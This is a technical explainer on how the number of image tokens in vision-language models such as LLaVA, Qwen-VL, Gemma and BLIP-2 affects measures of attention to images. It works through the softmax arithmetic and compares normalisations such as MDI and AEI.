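# Comparing attention and attribution to images across models with different numbers of image tokens

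## What are image tokens, and why does their number differ between models?

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so it can answer a question about a photograph, a chart or a scanned page. In most of these models, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, and the language model processes them in the same sequence as the vectors that stand for words. Each vector that stands for the image in that sequence is an image token. One model may use 32 image tokens for a picture that another represents with nearly 3,000.

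To compare how much two models rely on what a picture shows, researchers often measure how much of each model's attention falls on the image tokens, or how much credit an attribution method assigns to them. The number of image tokens alone can change both measurements.

### From pixels to tokens

LLaVA, a family of open models that began in 2023, is the older standard testbed for this research and has one of the simplest designs. Most studies use LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* and built around an existing image encoder called CLIP. The encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 336 / 14 = 24 patches per side and 24 × 24 = 576 in total. Each patch becomes a vector, and the encoder's layers then mix information between patches. The encoder outputs 576 vectors,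 one per patch position, each reflecting the patch's surroundings as well as its own pixels.

These vectors differ in width from the language model's word vectors, so a connector converts them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the original LLaVA, whose connector is a single matrix $W$. The image tokens are $H = WZ$, where $Z$ holds the encoder's outputs. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead. Both connectors convert each vector separately, so 576 vectors become 576 image tokens. The model then joins these tokens to the word vectors of the instruction, as *Imp* (2024) describes, and generates its answer one token at a time. Some tables, including the one in *Semantic Equitable Clustering* (2024), give 577 tokens because they count an extra vector that CLIP produces for the whole image. LLaVA implementations normally drop this vector.

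### What an attention weight is

The language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. A head moves information between positions in the sequence. Suppose it is computing an update for one position, the query position. It derives a query vector $q$ from that position, and a key vector $k_j$ from every position $j$ that it can draw on, which in these models means the query position itself and everything before it. The softmax function then turns the match between query and keys into weights:

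$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors and $n$ is the number of available positions. Every weight is positive, and the weights sum to 1 because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators. The head's output is $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is a value vector that the head computes from position $j$.

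The image tokens share a total attention weight of 1 with the words of the question, the standing instructions and the marker that opens the sequence. The summed image attention is the sum of the weights on the image tokens, a number between 0 and 1. Dividing it by the number of image tokens gives the per-token image attention. Because the total is fixed, adding image tokens can change both numbers even if nothing else about the model changes.

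In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured attention to images in nine LLaVA-type models, using counting questions whose answer is a single digit. For each head in each layer, they recorded the attention weights from the position that produces the digit, summed them over the image tokens, and averaged over 5,700 samples. The average input was 650 tokens long, of which 576 came from the image, so the image's token share (its fraction of all input tokens) was about 89%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this method gives a grid of 1,024 numbers, all for one query position. Reducing "attention to the image" to one figure requires choosing which heads, layers and query positions to average over, and different papers may choose differently.

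### One model, several counts

LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, which makes small print illegible. Its successor LLaVA-NeXT, also called LLaVA-1.6, divides the picture into tiles and uses an encoder with the same input size. It encodes each tile separately, along with an overview, which is a shrunken copy of the whole picture. The tiles can form a two-by-two grid or a strip of up to four, for a maximum of 672 by 672 or 336 by 1,344 pixels (LLaVA, 2024). A later post from the same team (LLaVA, 2024) gives the general token count as $(a \times b + 1) \times T$ for a grid of $a$ by $b$ tiles with $T$ tokens each. At 576 tokens per tile, four tiles and an overview make 5 × 576 = 2,880 tokens.

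Papers also report 2,304 or about 1,500 image tokens for this model, and Bi and colleagues report both. The larger figure is 4 × 576, which counts the tiles but not the overview.

The smaller one comes from the picture's shape. A photograph that is not square does not fill a square grid, and the model pads the rest. Liu and colleagues had already dealt with this in LLaVA-1.5-HD, an experimental high-resolution variant, by discarding the vectors that covered only padding and adding a special token to the end of each row so that the language model could recover the picture's shape. The LLaVA-NeXT code in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, does the same. For a large square picture it produces 48 × 48 = 2,304 tile tokens, 48 row-end tokens and 576 overview tokens, or 2,928 in total. A 3:2 landscape photograph fills only 32 of the 48 rows, so it gets 32 × 48 = 1,536 tile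 tokens, 32 row-end tokens and 576 overview tokens, or 2,144 in total. The 1,536 is a likely source of the "about 1,500".

These figures are not interchangeable, though none is a misprint. Depending on which one a researcher picks, LLaVA-NeXT has 2.7 to 5.1 times as many image tokens as LLaVA-1.5, and any score that divides by the token count varies with that choice. It is safest to count the tokens that actually entered the model for each image.

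### How newer models set the number

More tokens capture more detail but require more computation. The LLaVA team measured both effects on a small model by pooling the 729 tokens of each tile down to 183. Training time fell from six and a half hours to a little over four. Accuracy fell from 58.8 to 46.9 on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, but rose slightly, from 51.1 to 52.2, on AI2D, a set of questions about school-science diagrams. Model designers have balanced detail against computation in quite different ways.

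Some models reduce the number of image tokens by merging neighbouring patches. Google's Gemma 3 takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. It then averages these down to a 16 × 16 grid, so 256 tokens enter the language model (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Each Gemma 3 image token summarises 16 patches, while each LLaVA-1.5 image token corresponds to one.

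The Qwen-VL models from Alibaba also merge, but they do not force the picture to a standard size. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network compresses each two-by-two block of encoder outputs into one token, and the number of tokens varies with the image. For a picture of $H$ by $W$ pixels and patches $p$ pixels wide, *VTCBench* (2025) gives formulas that amount to

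$$N = \frac{H \times W}{(2p)^2}$$

with $p = 14$ for Qwen2.5-VL and for Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL, and $p = 16$ for Qwen3-VL. Doubling both sides of the picture quadruples the count. It follows that Qwen3-VL has no "number of image tokens" that one could look up; it has a number for a given picture after a given resizing. In the set-up of *CoVeR* (2026), a study of questions about three-dimensional scenes, it was 300 tokens per image, against 391 for Qwen2.5-VL and 729 for LLaVA-OneVision, a later member of the LLaVA family.

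How much the token count grows with image size depends on the model. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, ran 26 models at image sizes from 224 pixels to 8K. The count grew substantially in the Qwen-VL models but changed little in the InternVL family, which cuts images into tiles.

Gemma 4 lets users choose a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per image, according to Google's *Vision understanding* page. The default can also change. On the model's repository, lucianommartins proposed a fourfold increase in *Raise per-image vision soft-token budget from 280 to 1120*. Two groups reporting results for "Gemma 4" could therefore be using token counts that differ by a factor of sixteen.

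An older approach fixes the number of tokens. BLIP-2 (2023) places a small network called a Q-Former between the encoder and the language model. The Q-Former has 32 learned query vectors, each of which gathers information from all the encoder outputs and becomes one token. The language model therefore receives 32 tokens for any image (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Capability in Token Space*). These tokens have no fixed place in the image, so it makes little sense to match each one to a patch.

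For one and the same image of 896 by 896 pixels, the designs compare as follows.

| Model | What sets the count | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 32 learned queries | 32 |
| Gemma 3 | pooling to a 16 × 16 grid | 256 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | one token per patch, after shrinking to 336 × 336 pixels | 576 |
| Qwen3-VL | image size; 16-pixel patches in blocks of four | 784 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL | image size; 14-pixel patches in blocks of four | 1,024 |
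| Gemma 4 | a budget that the user chooses | 70 to 1,120 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | four tiles, row-end tokens and an overview | 2,928 |

Two models with the same number of image tokens are not necessarily equivalent. Qwen3-VL takes features from three depths of its image encoder and adds them to the image positions in the first three layers of the language model, a technique called DeepStack. This gives the language model more visual information without adding tokens.

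All the models in the table place image tokens and words in one sequence, which Li and colleagues call the dominant design. Flamingo, a DeepMind model from 2022, instead keeps images out of the word sequence and adds cross-attention layers between the ordinary layers of the language model. In these added layers, the queries come from the text, while the keys and values come only from the image. The softmax runs over image vectors alone, so the summed image attention is always 1 by construction. A researcher would learn nothing about either model by comparing this 1 with a value of, say, 0.3 from LLaVA. Flamingo also passes the output of these layers through a learned gate. If the gate were nearly shut, almost nothing from the image would reach the text, but the attention weights would still sum to 1.

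Some models fall between the two designs. T5Gemma 2, an encoder-decoder relative of Gemma 3, puts the image tokens into its encoder's input. Its decoder merges attention to the encoder's output with attention to its own earlier text, so the two again share one fixed total.

### What "relies on the image" can mean

Flamingo's gate shows that an attention weight can be a poor measure of what people usually want to know. The claim that a model "relies on the image" can mean any of three things.

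It can mean that the image tokens receive attention, as measured by the weights $\alpha_j$. Checking this takes little extra compute, since any open model computes these weights anyway.

Attention to an image can mean that information passes from the image to the position where the model forms its answer. This depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights, because an attention head's output from the image is the sum of $\alpha_j v_j$ over the image tokens. A large weight on a very short value vector moves almost no information. This is roughly what happens with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much attention but contribute little information. Information can also travel indirectly. Visual detail may pass into the question tokens in early layers, and from there to the answer position in later layers. The attention weights in those later layers then fall on text,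 even though the information came from the image.

It can also mean that the output depends on the image, so that the model would have answered differently with a different picture or none. This is visual reliance in the strict sense, and most claims in the literature require it. Claims that a model answers from the wording of the question without using the picture, or that a new version uses the picture more than the old one did, are predictions about what would happen if the picture changed. Attention weights from a single run cannot establish that, because a head may gather visual detail that later layers never use. Claims about mechanism, such as which heads fetch the colour of an object, concern the passing of information, which researchers can study directly.

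In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) asked six models to name an object in a marked region of a photograph, and added visual noise to the object, its surroundings or both. The models were right about 80% of the time on unaltered photographs but only about 50% of the time with moderate noise on the object, so their answers depended on those pixels. Yet in LLaVA-OneVision, the only model whose attention they examined, the same noise tended to raise the share of attention on the object when the model still answered correctly. This contrast between attention and accuracy is only suggestive, because the accuracy figures pool six models and the attention result comes from a single small one. Merlo and colleagues also expected from the start that the object would draw at most half as much attention as its surroundings, because the surroundings cover more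 of the picture.

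## What happens to attention when the number of image tokens grows?

Under the softmax formula, adding image tokens raises the image's total share of attention and lowers the weight on each token, unless the head's scores change to offset these effects.

### The arithmetic for one head

Take a query position that can draw on $M$ image tokens and $T$ text tokens, counting everything outside the image as text. Each token $j$ has a score $s_j = q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, and its numerator in the softmax is $e^{s_j}$, the exponentiated score. Let $v$ be the mean exponentiated score of the image tokens and $t$ that of the text tokens. The image tokens add $Mv$ to the denominator and the text tokens add $Tt$, so the summed image attention is

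$$A = \frac{Mv}{Mv + Tt}$$

The odds of image against text separate the effect of counting from the effect of content:

$$\frac{A}{1-A} = \frac{M}{T} \cdot \frac{v}{t}$$

The ratio $M/T$ depends only on the token counts, while $v/t$ depends on how well the query matches the image tokens compared with the text tokens. If $T$, $v$ and $t$ stay fixed, having five times as many image tokens multiplies the odds by five. The attention per image token is $A/M = v/(Mv + Tt)$, which falls as $M$ grows.

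The same change in odds can produce different changes in percentage. A fivefold increase in image tokens raises a head's summed image attention from 10% to 36%, from 50% to 83%, or from 90% to 98%. An average of summed image attention over many heads therefore depends on each head's starting percentage as well as on the number of image tokens.

Because $v$ is a mean of exponentials, a few high scores can dominate it. If 575 image tokens have a score of 0 and one has a score of 6, the mean score is about 0.01, but $v$ is about 1.7. The high-scoring token adds $e^6 \approx 403$ to the denominator, while each of the others adds 1.

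If all scores are equal, so that $v = t$, the head attends equally to every token, and its summed image attention is the image's token share, $M/(M+T)$. Assume 70 text tokens, which is close to the average in the counting questions that Bi and colleagues used. With LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, the image gets 576/646 = 89.2% of the attention. With 2,880 tokens, the figure for LLaVA-NeXT without row-end tokens, it gets 2,880/2,950 = 97.6%. The share would be 31.4% with BLIP-2's 32 tokens and 78.5% with Gemma 3's 256.

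Summed image attention would therefore make LLaVA-NeXT seem to rely on the image three times as much as BLIP-2, although the head ignores content in both. Per-token image attention reverses the order, with 0.98% for BLIP-2 and 0.034% for LLaVA-NeXT. A longer prompt can also widen the gap in summed attention. With 700 text tokens instead of 70, the indifferent head gives the image 45.1% of its attention at 576 image tokens and 80.4% at 2,880, so the gap grows from 8 percentage points to 35. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) and the Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) both adjust for token counts, in different ways.

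### Three meanings of "dilution"

Researchers often say that more tokens "dilute" attention. This can mean less weight per token, less weight on the part of the image that matters for the question, or less weight on the image as a whole. These don't always happen together, as the indifferent head shows. Suppose 36 of the 576 image tokens cover the object a question is about, and we change the input in three ways.

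| Input | Weight per image token | Weight on the object | Weight on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 image tokens (36 on the object), 70 text tokens | 0.155% | 5.6% | 89.2% |
| Same image cut into 2,880 tokens (180 on the object) | 0.034% | 6.1% | 97.6% |
| 2,304 background tokens added (still 36 on the object) | 0.034% | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| 630 text tokens added | 0.078% | 2.8% | 45.1% |

The second row shows refinement, which cuts the same image into more tokens without changing its content. Weight per token falls by more than three quarters because the object's attention is spread over five times as many tokens, but the object and the image each receive slightly more attention in total. When background is added, the object loses attention to tokens that are useless for the question, even though the image as a whole gains attention. Only adding text reduces attention to the image as a whole.

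The literature uses "dilution" to mean several different things. *Make Each Token Count* (2026), a study of which stored tokens a language model can discard, defines it as the fraction of attention on distractors. It proves that severe dilution is unavoidable when many distractors score nearly as high as the useful tokens. *FocuSFT* (2026) uses the word for attention lost to favoured positions and attention sinks. In its example, only 13.5% of attention went to the content of the context after standard fine-tuning, compared with 41.4% after its own training method. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) adds "dilution along the depth", in which an early layer contributes a shrinking fraction of what later layers read, regardless of the input's length.

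For vision-language models, the best evidence of harm concerns attention weight on irrelevant regions. In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) ranked LLaVA-1.5's image tokens by the strength of their attention links with the text, averaged over layers. Blocking attention between the text and the lowest-ranked 90% of image tokens left accuracy roughly stable, while blocking it for the top 10% cut accuracy by more than half on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs.

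To see how much the right amount of blocking could help, they also tried several fractions of blocked tokens for each image, such as 10% to 90% in steps of 10, and counted the answer as correct if any fraction produced it. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.6% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and from 47.8% to 49.9% on TextVQA. These gains are upper limits because the procedure uses the correct answer to choose the fraction. Some of the improvement may also come from having several attempts at each question. Still, the blocking results suggest that LLaVA-1.5 can answer a given question without using most of its image tokens as direct sources for the text, so a fall in weight per token does not by itself indicate a problem.

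### More tokens or more detail?

In practice, extra tokens usually come with a higher resolution rather than from refinement alone, and the added detail may be relevant to the query. If the new tokens match the query well, $v$ rises along with $M$, and the summed image attention grows faster than it would from the counting term alone. If the detail is irrelevant, $v$ may stay the same or fall.

*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how higher resolution can improve accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was shown the four most recent frames of a video at two sizes. The frames took up about 255 tokens at 224 by 224 pixels and about 2,299 at 672 by 672. The model's accuracy at reading text in the frames rose from 53.7% at the smaller size to 65.8% at the larger. Qwen3-VL-8B improved more, from 62.4% to 87.3%.

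With the extra tokens, Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy on questions about past events fell from 57.9% to 47.5%. Nearly all of that decline came from one of the three question types, questions with a false premise, where accuracy dropped from 86.6% to 52.7%. Accuracy on another type rose by almost five points, and Qwen3-VL's average on past events rose slightly. The decline therefore looks more like a weakness of one model on one kind of question than a general effect of having nine times as many tokens.

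If LLaVA-NeXT gives more attention to images than LLaVA-1.5, the cause could be the larger number of image tokens, the finer image detail or a change in training. We can't tell which from summed image attention. Experiments that copy image tokens come closer to isolating the effect of token count, because they add tokens without adding detail.

### Why trained models depart from the arithmetic

The derivation keeps $v$ and $t$ fixed while $M$ changes, but they can differ between two separately trained models. Training shapes the queries and keys, so it can offset a fivefold increase in image tokens by lowering every image score by $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$.

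That shift is modest by the standards of real models. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) measured the difference between the highest and lowest score in each head of two Gemma language models, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The difference averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one.

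The LLaVA models depart from the indifferent head by different amounts in different layers. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) examined four models from the LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT generations in *LLaVA-Mini*. In early layers, the image tokens received much of the attention, spread fairly evenly among them. In deep layers, over 80% of attention went to the instruction tokens, although these make up a small minority of the input.

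With 576 image tokens and 70 text tokens, a summed image attention of 20% implies that $t$ is about 33 times as large as $v$. With 2,880 image tokens, the ratio is about 165. So if summed image attention stays below 20% in the deep layers of both generations, their scores must differ enough to offset the difference in token count. Attention sinks probably explain part of this, since the instruction tokens include the text at the start of the sequence, where sinks often form.

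Even in plain text, distractor tokens differ greatly in how much they affect attention. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) compared misleading documents, which resemble the right answer, with unrelated ones in the small set of heads that retrieve information from long contexts. A token from a misleading document added about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as a token from an unrelated one. The ratio was nearly 3,000 when misleading documents made up 1% of the distractors, and about 60 when they made up 90%. We therefore can't infer much about these heads from the number of tokens without knowing what the tokens are.

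A large shift in attention need not produce a large shift in accuracy either. Li and colleagues derive the same arithmetic for video frames as for image and text. If recent frames hold half of a head's attention, adding older frames with twice as many tokens and the same mean exponentiated score leaves the recent frames with a quarter. They ran nearly this experiment on Qwen2.5-VL, adding raw older frames to raise the count from 255 tokens to 765. Accuracy on questions about the current scene fell only from 55.6% to 53.9%. Accuracy on questions with a false premise fell from 86.6% to 29.0%, so the added frames did affect the model, but mostly not by hiding the current scene.

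The indifferent head is therefore a baseline for interpreting measurements, not a prediction of what a trained model will do. With 70 text tokens, a summed image attention of 60% is well below the baseline for LLaVA-1.5 and well above it for BLIP-2.

### How softmax attention spreads with length

The same arithmetic limits how sharply a head can focus on one token. To put half its attention on one token among $N$, a head must score that token about $\ln N$ higher than the rest, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out. This margin is 6.4 for 576 tokens and 8.0 for 2,880.

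Veličković and colleagues prove a general version. If the scores in a head never differ by more than $\delta$, then each of the $n$ weights satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta} \le \alpha_j \le \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}$$

so every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ once the sequence is long enough. They call this dispersion. They also show that $\delta$ must have a limit in any ordinary transformer with a finite vocabulary, because every layer maps a bounded set of inputs to a bounded set of outputs. A sharp head can postpone dispersion but not escape it.

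How soon this matters depends heavily on the spread, $\delta$. At a spread of 5.7, the largest weight a single token can have is about 31% in a sequence of 646 tokens and 9% in one of 2,950. But the widest spread in the larger Gemma model was 32.7, and a head with that spread could put most of its attention on one token among trillions. Some heads will therefore never approach the theorem's limit in use.

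Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16, then tested it on larger sets. Accuracy fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. These larger sets exceeded the training length, whereas a vision-language model trained on 2,880 image tokens has had the chance to learn attention scores that suit that number.

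Another common measure of spread is attention entropy, $-\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$, which is zero when one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when the weights are equal. According to *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), softmax entropy approaches $\ln n$ as the sequence grows if the scores are bounded. For image tokens, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Diffusion Model Adaptation for Variable-Sized Text-to-Image Synthesis*, derive a more specific formula. If the scores follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the entropy over $N$ tokens is approximately

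$$\ln N - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

Going from 576 to 2,880 image tokens thus adds 1.6 to the entropy at the same spread of scores. The exponential of the entropy, which can be read as the effective number of tokens that share the attention, is $N e^{-\sigma^2/2}$, a constant fraction of $N$. With $\sigma = 2$ it is 13.5%, or 78 tokens out of 576 and 390 out of 2,880. Under refinement, both amount to the same fraction of the picture. When two models have different token counts, the one with the higher raw entropy therefore may not attend more broadly.

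### Scaling the scores with length

Most proposed remedies multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence, which widens the gaps between them. Nakanishi (2025) found one such factor by experiment in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*. A language model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for every sequence length up to 1,024, and these values closely followed a logarithmic curve. Scalable-Softmax therefore multiplies each score by $s \ln n$, where $n$ is the sequence length and $s$ is learned separately for each head. To receive most of the attention, a token's score then has to exceed the others by only about $1/s$ at any length, whereas with standard softmax the required gap grows like $\ln n$.

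Nakanishi trained models at a length of 1,024 and asked them to retrieve a seven-digit number from a long text. The model with Scalable-Softmax still succeeded fairly reliably at about ten times the training length, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. Swapping Scalable-Softmax in after training helped much less. The comparison between the two models probably overstates the role of dispersion, because Nakanishi also changed a position-encoding setting by a factor of 50 before the test, which harmed the standard model even at short lengths. In separate tests, *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) found that Scalable-Softmax improved performance beyond the training length with almost every position encoding tried.

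Theorists disagree about how fast the factor should grow. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, prove that $\ln n$ is the critical rate in a simplified model where all tokens are about equally similar to one another. If the multiple of $\ln n$ is too small, attention becomes nearly uniform, and if it is too large, each token attends only to itself. They list Qwen's scaling and Scalable-Softmax under $\ln n$, but YaRN, which extends a model's context length, under $(\ln n)^2$. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) notes that other theories, which treat the scores as normally distributed, give $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

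Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, convincingly explain the disagreement. The right rate depends on how many tokens have scores close to the highest one, which varies between models. They tried different powers of $\ln n$ and found that a power of 2 to 2.5 worked best for Qwen-7B on texts longer than its training length. In a GPT model with 124 million parameters, the multipliers learned in training fitted a power of only 0.4 to 0.5. The first experiment measured prediction quality and the second measured learned multipliers, but neither supports $\ln n$ as a universal rate. For an increase from 646 to 2,950 tokens, $\sqrt{\ln n}$ multiplies the scores by 1.11, $\ln n$ by 1.23 and $(\ln n)^2$ by 1.52.

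A similar problem arises when image generators make pictures larger or smaller than their training images. Jin and colleagues scaled the attention scores of Stable Diffusion by the square root of the ratio $\ln N/\ln N_{\text{train}}$, without retraining. They measured image quality by FID, where lower is better. For a model trained at 512 by 512 pixels, FID improved from 74.6 to 41.9 at 224 by 224 pixels, where there are fewer tokens than in training, but only from 29.6 to 28.1 at 768 by 768, where there are more. *Boosting Resolution Generalization of Diffusion Transformers with Randomized Positional Encodings* (2025) uses the same ratio without the square root.

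Using one factor for all heads may also be too crude. In *UltraImage*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that multiplying all scores by 1.1 restored fine detail in oversized images, while 1.2 made their layout inconsistent. They therefore sharpened attention more in heads with a narrow focus than in heads with a broad one. Veličković and colleagues instead let the factor depend on the entropy of each set of weights. On their largest-item task, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. These gains are small compared with the accuracy lost as the number of items grew. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, describes further designs that compute the factor from the input.

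Another remedy is the sparse attention in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero, so adding irrelevant tokens need not reduce the weight on relevant ones. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tests adding a constant to the softmax denominator, which lets a head with no good match produce almost no output. The weights on the tokens then sum to less than 1, so low total attention to the image no longer implies high attention to the text.

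None of the length-dependent factors corrects the comparison between models. They multiply the scores, which sharpens any differences between them. When a head scores every token equally, the scores stay equal after multiplication, so 2,880 image tokens still get 97.6% of the attention.

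## Which normalisations of attention are in use, and what does each hold fixed?

The number of image tokens affects raw attention, so researchers often normalise it, for example by dividing by the number of tokens or by the image's share of the input. Each normalisation assumes something about how an unchanged head would behave if the same image were split into more tokens.

Training could lead a head to treat the new tokens in either of two ways. It might give each one the same score as the token it came from, so that the ratio of image attention to text attention grows in proportion to the number of image tokens. Or it might keep the total attention on the image fixed and divide it among the new tokens.

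The table below shows one head in both cases. The input has 70 text tokens. With 576 image tokens, the average text token gets ten times the weight of the average image token.

| Measure | 576 image tokens | 2,880 tokens, same scores | 2,880 tokens, same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed image attention | 45.1% | 80.4% | 45.1% |
| Attention per image token | 0.078% | 0.028% | 0.016% |
| MDI | 10 | 10 | 50 |
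| AEI for text | 5.1 | 8.2 | 23.1 |
| AEI for the image | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

None of these measures stays the same in both cases. Summed attention is stable if the head's total attention to the image stays the same, and the Modality Dominance Index (MDI) is stable if the head's attention scores do. Attention per token and both versions of the Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) change in both cases.

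### Summed attention

The simplest scheme adds up the attention weights on all image tokens. *LLaVA-Mini* (Zhang and colleagues) uses it to compare the layers of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT models. The formula averages over heads and query positions but does not divide by the number of image tokens, so the result is not a mean per token, although the paper's appendix calls it the average attention that each type of token receives. For LLaVA-NeXT, the sum covers both the overview and the tiles.

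The formula also excludes query positions that give no weight to the image, such as those in the system prompt, which comes before the image and so cannot attend to it. Including them would lower the average without any change in the model. Two papers that average over different positions can therefore report different summed attention for the same model.

Summed attention depends on the length of the text and, if the scores stay the same, on the number of image tokens, but not on how a head spreads its weight within the image. It is most informative when the model with more image tokens has the lower sum, because the extra tokens can't explain that under either assumption. They might explain a higher sum.

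### Attention per token

Dividing the sum by the number of image tokens usually overcorrects for the count. For one head, attention per image token is $v/(Mv + Tt)$, where $M$ and $T$ are the numbers of image and text tokens, and $v$ and $t$ are their mean exponentiated scores. Because $M is in the denominator, attention per token falls as $M$ grows, even if $v$, $t$ and $T$ stay the same. The fall is small only when the text holds nearly all the attention. Going from 576 to 2,880 image tokens with the same scores lowers the figure by about 4% for a head that gives the image 1% of its attention at 576 tokens, but by almost two thirds for the head in the table.

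Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, used a per-token measure to study how models learn from worked examples in the prompt, each made up of an image, a question and its answer. For every layer, they took the attention from the last position of the prompt and computed the average weight per image token and per text token in four examples. They call this Relative Attention per Token and credit it to *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), a study of why models answer wrongly even when they attend to the right part of a picture.

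In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text tokens received more attention than image tokens in every layer, and the image tokens' share looked negligible. In Gemma-3-12B, text received more attention in some layers and images in others. This difference in pattern is fairly safe to rely on, because each model has the same number of image tokens in all its layers. The heights of the two models' curves can't safely be compared, because Gemma 3 gives every image 256 tokens, or 1,024 for four examples, while Qwen2.5-VL's count depends on each image's size.

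Calling the attention to image tokens "negligible" can also mislead. With enough image tokens, the image as a whole can get more than half of the attention even when each image token gets a thirtieth of the weight of a text token.

*Seeing but Not Believing* reports that attention moves from text to image as the layers deepen, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in LLaVA models. The choice between summed and per-token attention does not explain this apparent conflict, because the number of image tokens is the same in every layer, and dividing every layer's figure by the same number can't turn a fall into a rise. The difference may instead come from the models, the tasks, the query positions or the treatment of attention sinks.

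### MDI and AEI

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, introduced both indices to study how much models favour text over images, video, audio and other inputs. They record the attention from each generated token to the input, then rescale it so that the text and non-text parts add up to 1. If $A$ is the image's part, the MDI is

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{(1-A)/T}{A/M}$$

An MDI above 1 means that the average text token gets more attention than the average image token. For a single head, substituting the formula for the odds reduces the MDI to $t/v$. Both token counts cancel, so the MDI depends only on how well the query matches the two kinds of token. Within one head, this is exactly the correction needed under the same-scores assumption.

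The AEI divides a modality's share of attention by its token share. For text, it is

$$\text{AEI}_{\text{text}} = \frac{1-A}{T/(M+T)}$$

Wu and colleagues interpret the AEI as a measure of how efficiently a modality turns tokens into attention, but its ceiling depends on the token counts. Since $1-A$ cannot exceed 1, the AEI for text cannot exceed $(M+T)/T$, the inverse of text's share of the tokens. With 70 text tokens, the ceiling is 9.2 at 576 image tokens and 42 at 2,880. A model with few image tokens therefore can't reach a high AEI for text, even if all its attention goes to text.

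The same index for the image is $A$ divided by $M/(M+T)$. The denominator is also the summed image attention of an indifferent head, which scores every token equally, so "ratio to the indifferent baseline" and "AEI for the image" are the same number. It also has a ceiling, $(M+T)/M$, which is barely above 1 when image tokens make up most of the input.

The two versions of the AEI can support opposite conclusions. If the head in the table has five times as many image tokens but the same scores, its AEI for text rises from 5.1 to 8.2, which looks like a shift towards text. Its AEI for the image also rises, from 0.51 to 0.82, which looks like a shift towards the image. As the image's share of the input tokens approaches 100%, the AEI for the image approaches 1 and the AEI for text approaches the MDI.

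The MDI equals the AEI for text divided by the AEI for the image. When text has the advantage, the AEI for the image is below 1, so the AEI for text must lie between 1 and the MDI. This gives a quick check on published figures.

### The same two models under five schemes

Wu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that leaves out questions a model can answer from the text alone. Qwen2.5-VL had 3,584 image tokens and LLaVA-1.5 had 576. Both had about 118 text tokens, so the comparison isolates the image side quite well. The figures below are for the last two layers. The AEI values follow from the summed attention and the token counts.

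| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Seems to favour the image more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed image attention | 0.544 | 0.284 | Qwen2.5-VL |
| Attention per image token | 0.00015 | 0.00049 | LLaVA-1.5 |
| MDI (higher favours text) | 33.1 | 15.6 | LLaVA-1.5 |
| AEI for text (higher favours text) | about 14 | about 4.2 | LLaVA-1.5 |
| AEI for the image, or ratio to the indifferent baseline | 0.56 | 0.34 | Qwen2.5-VL |

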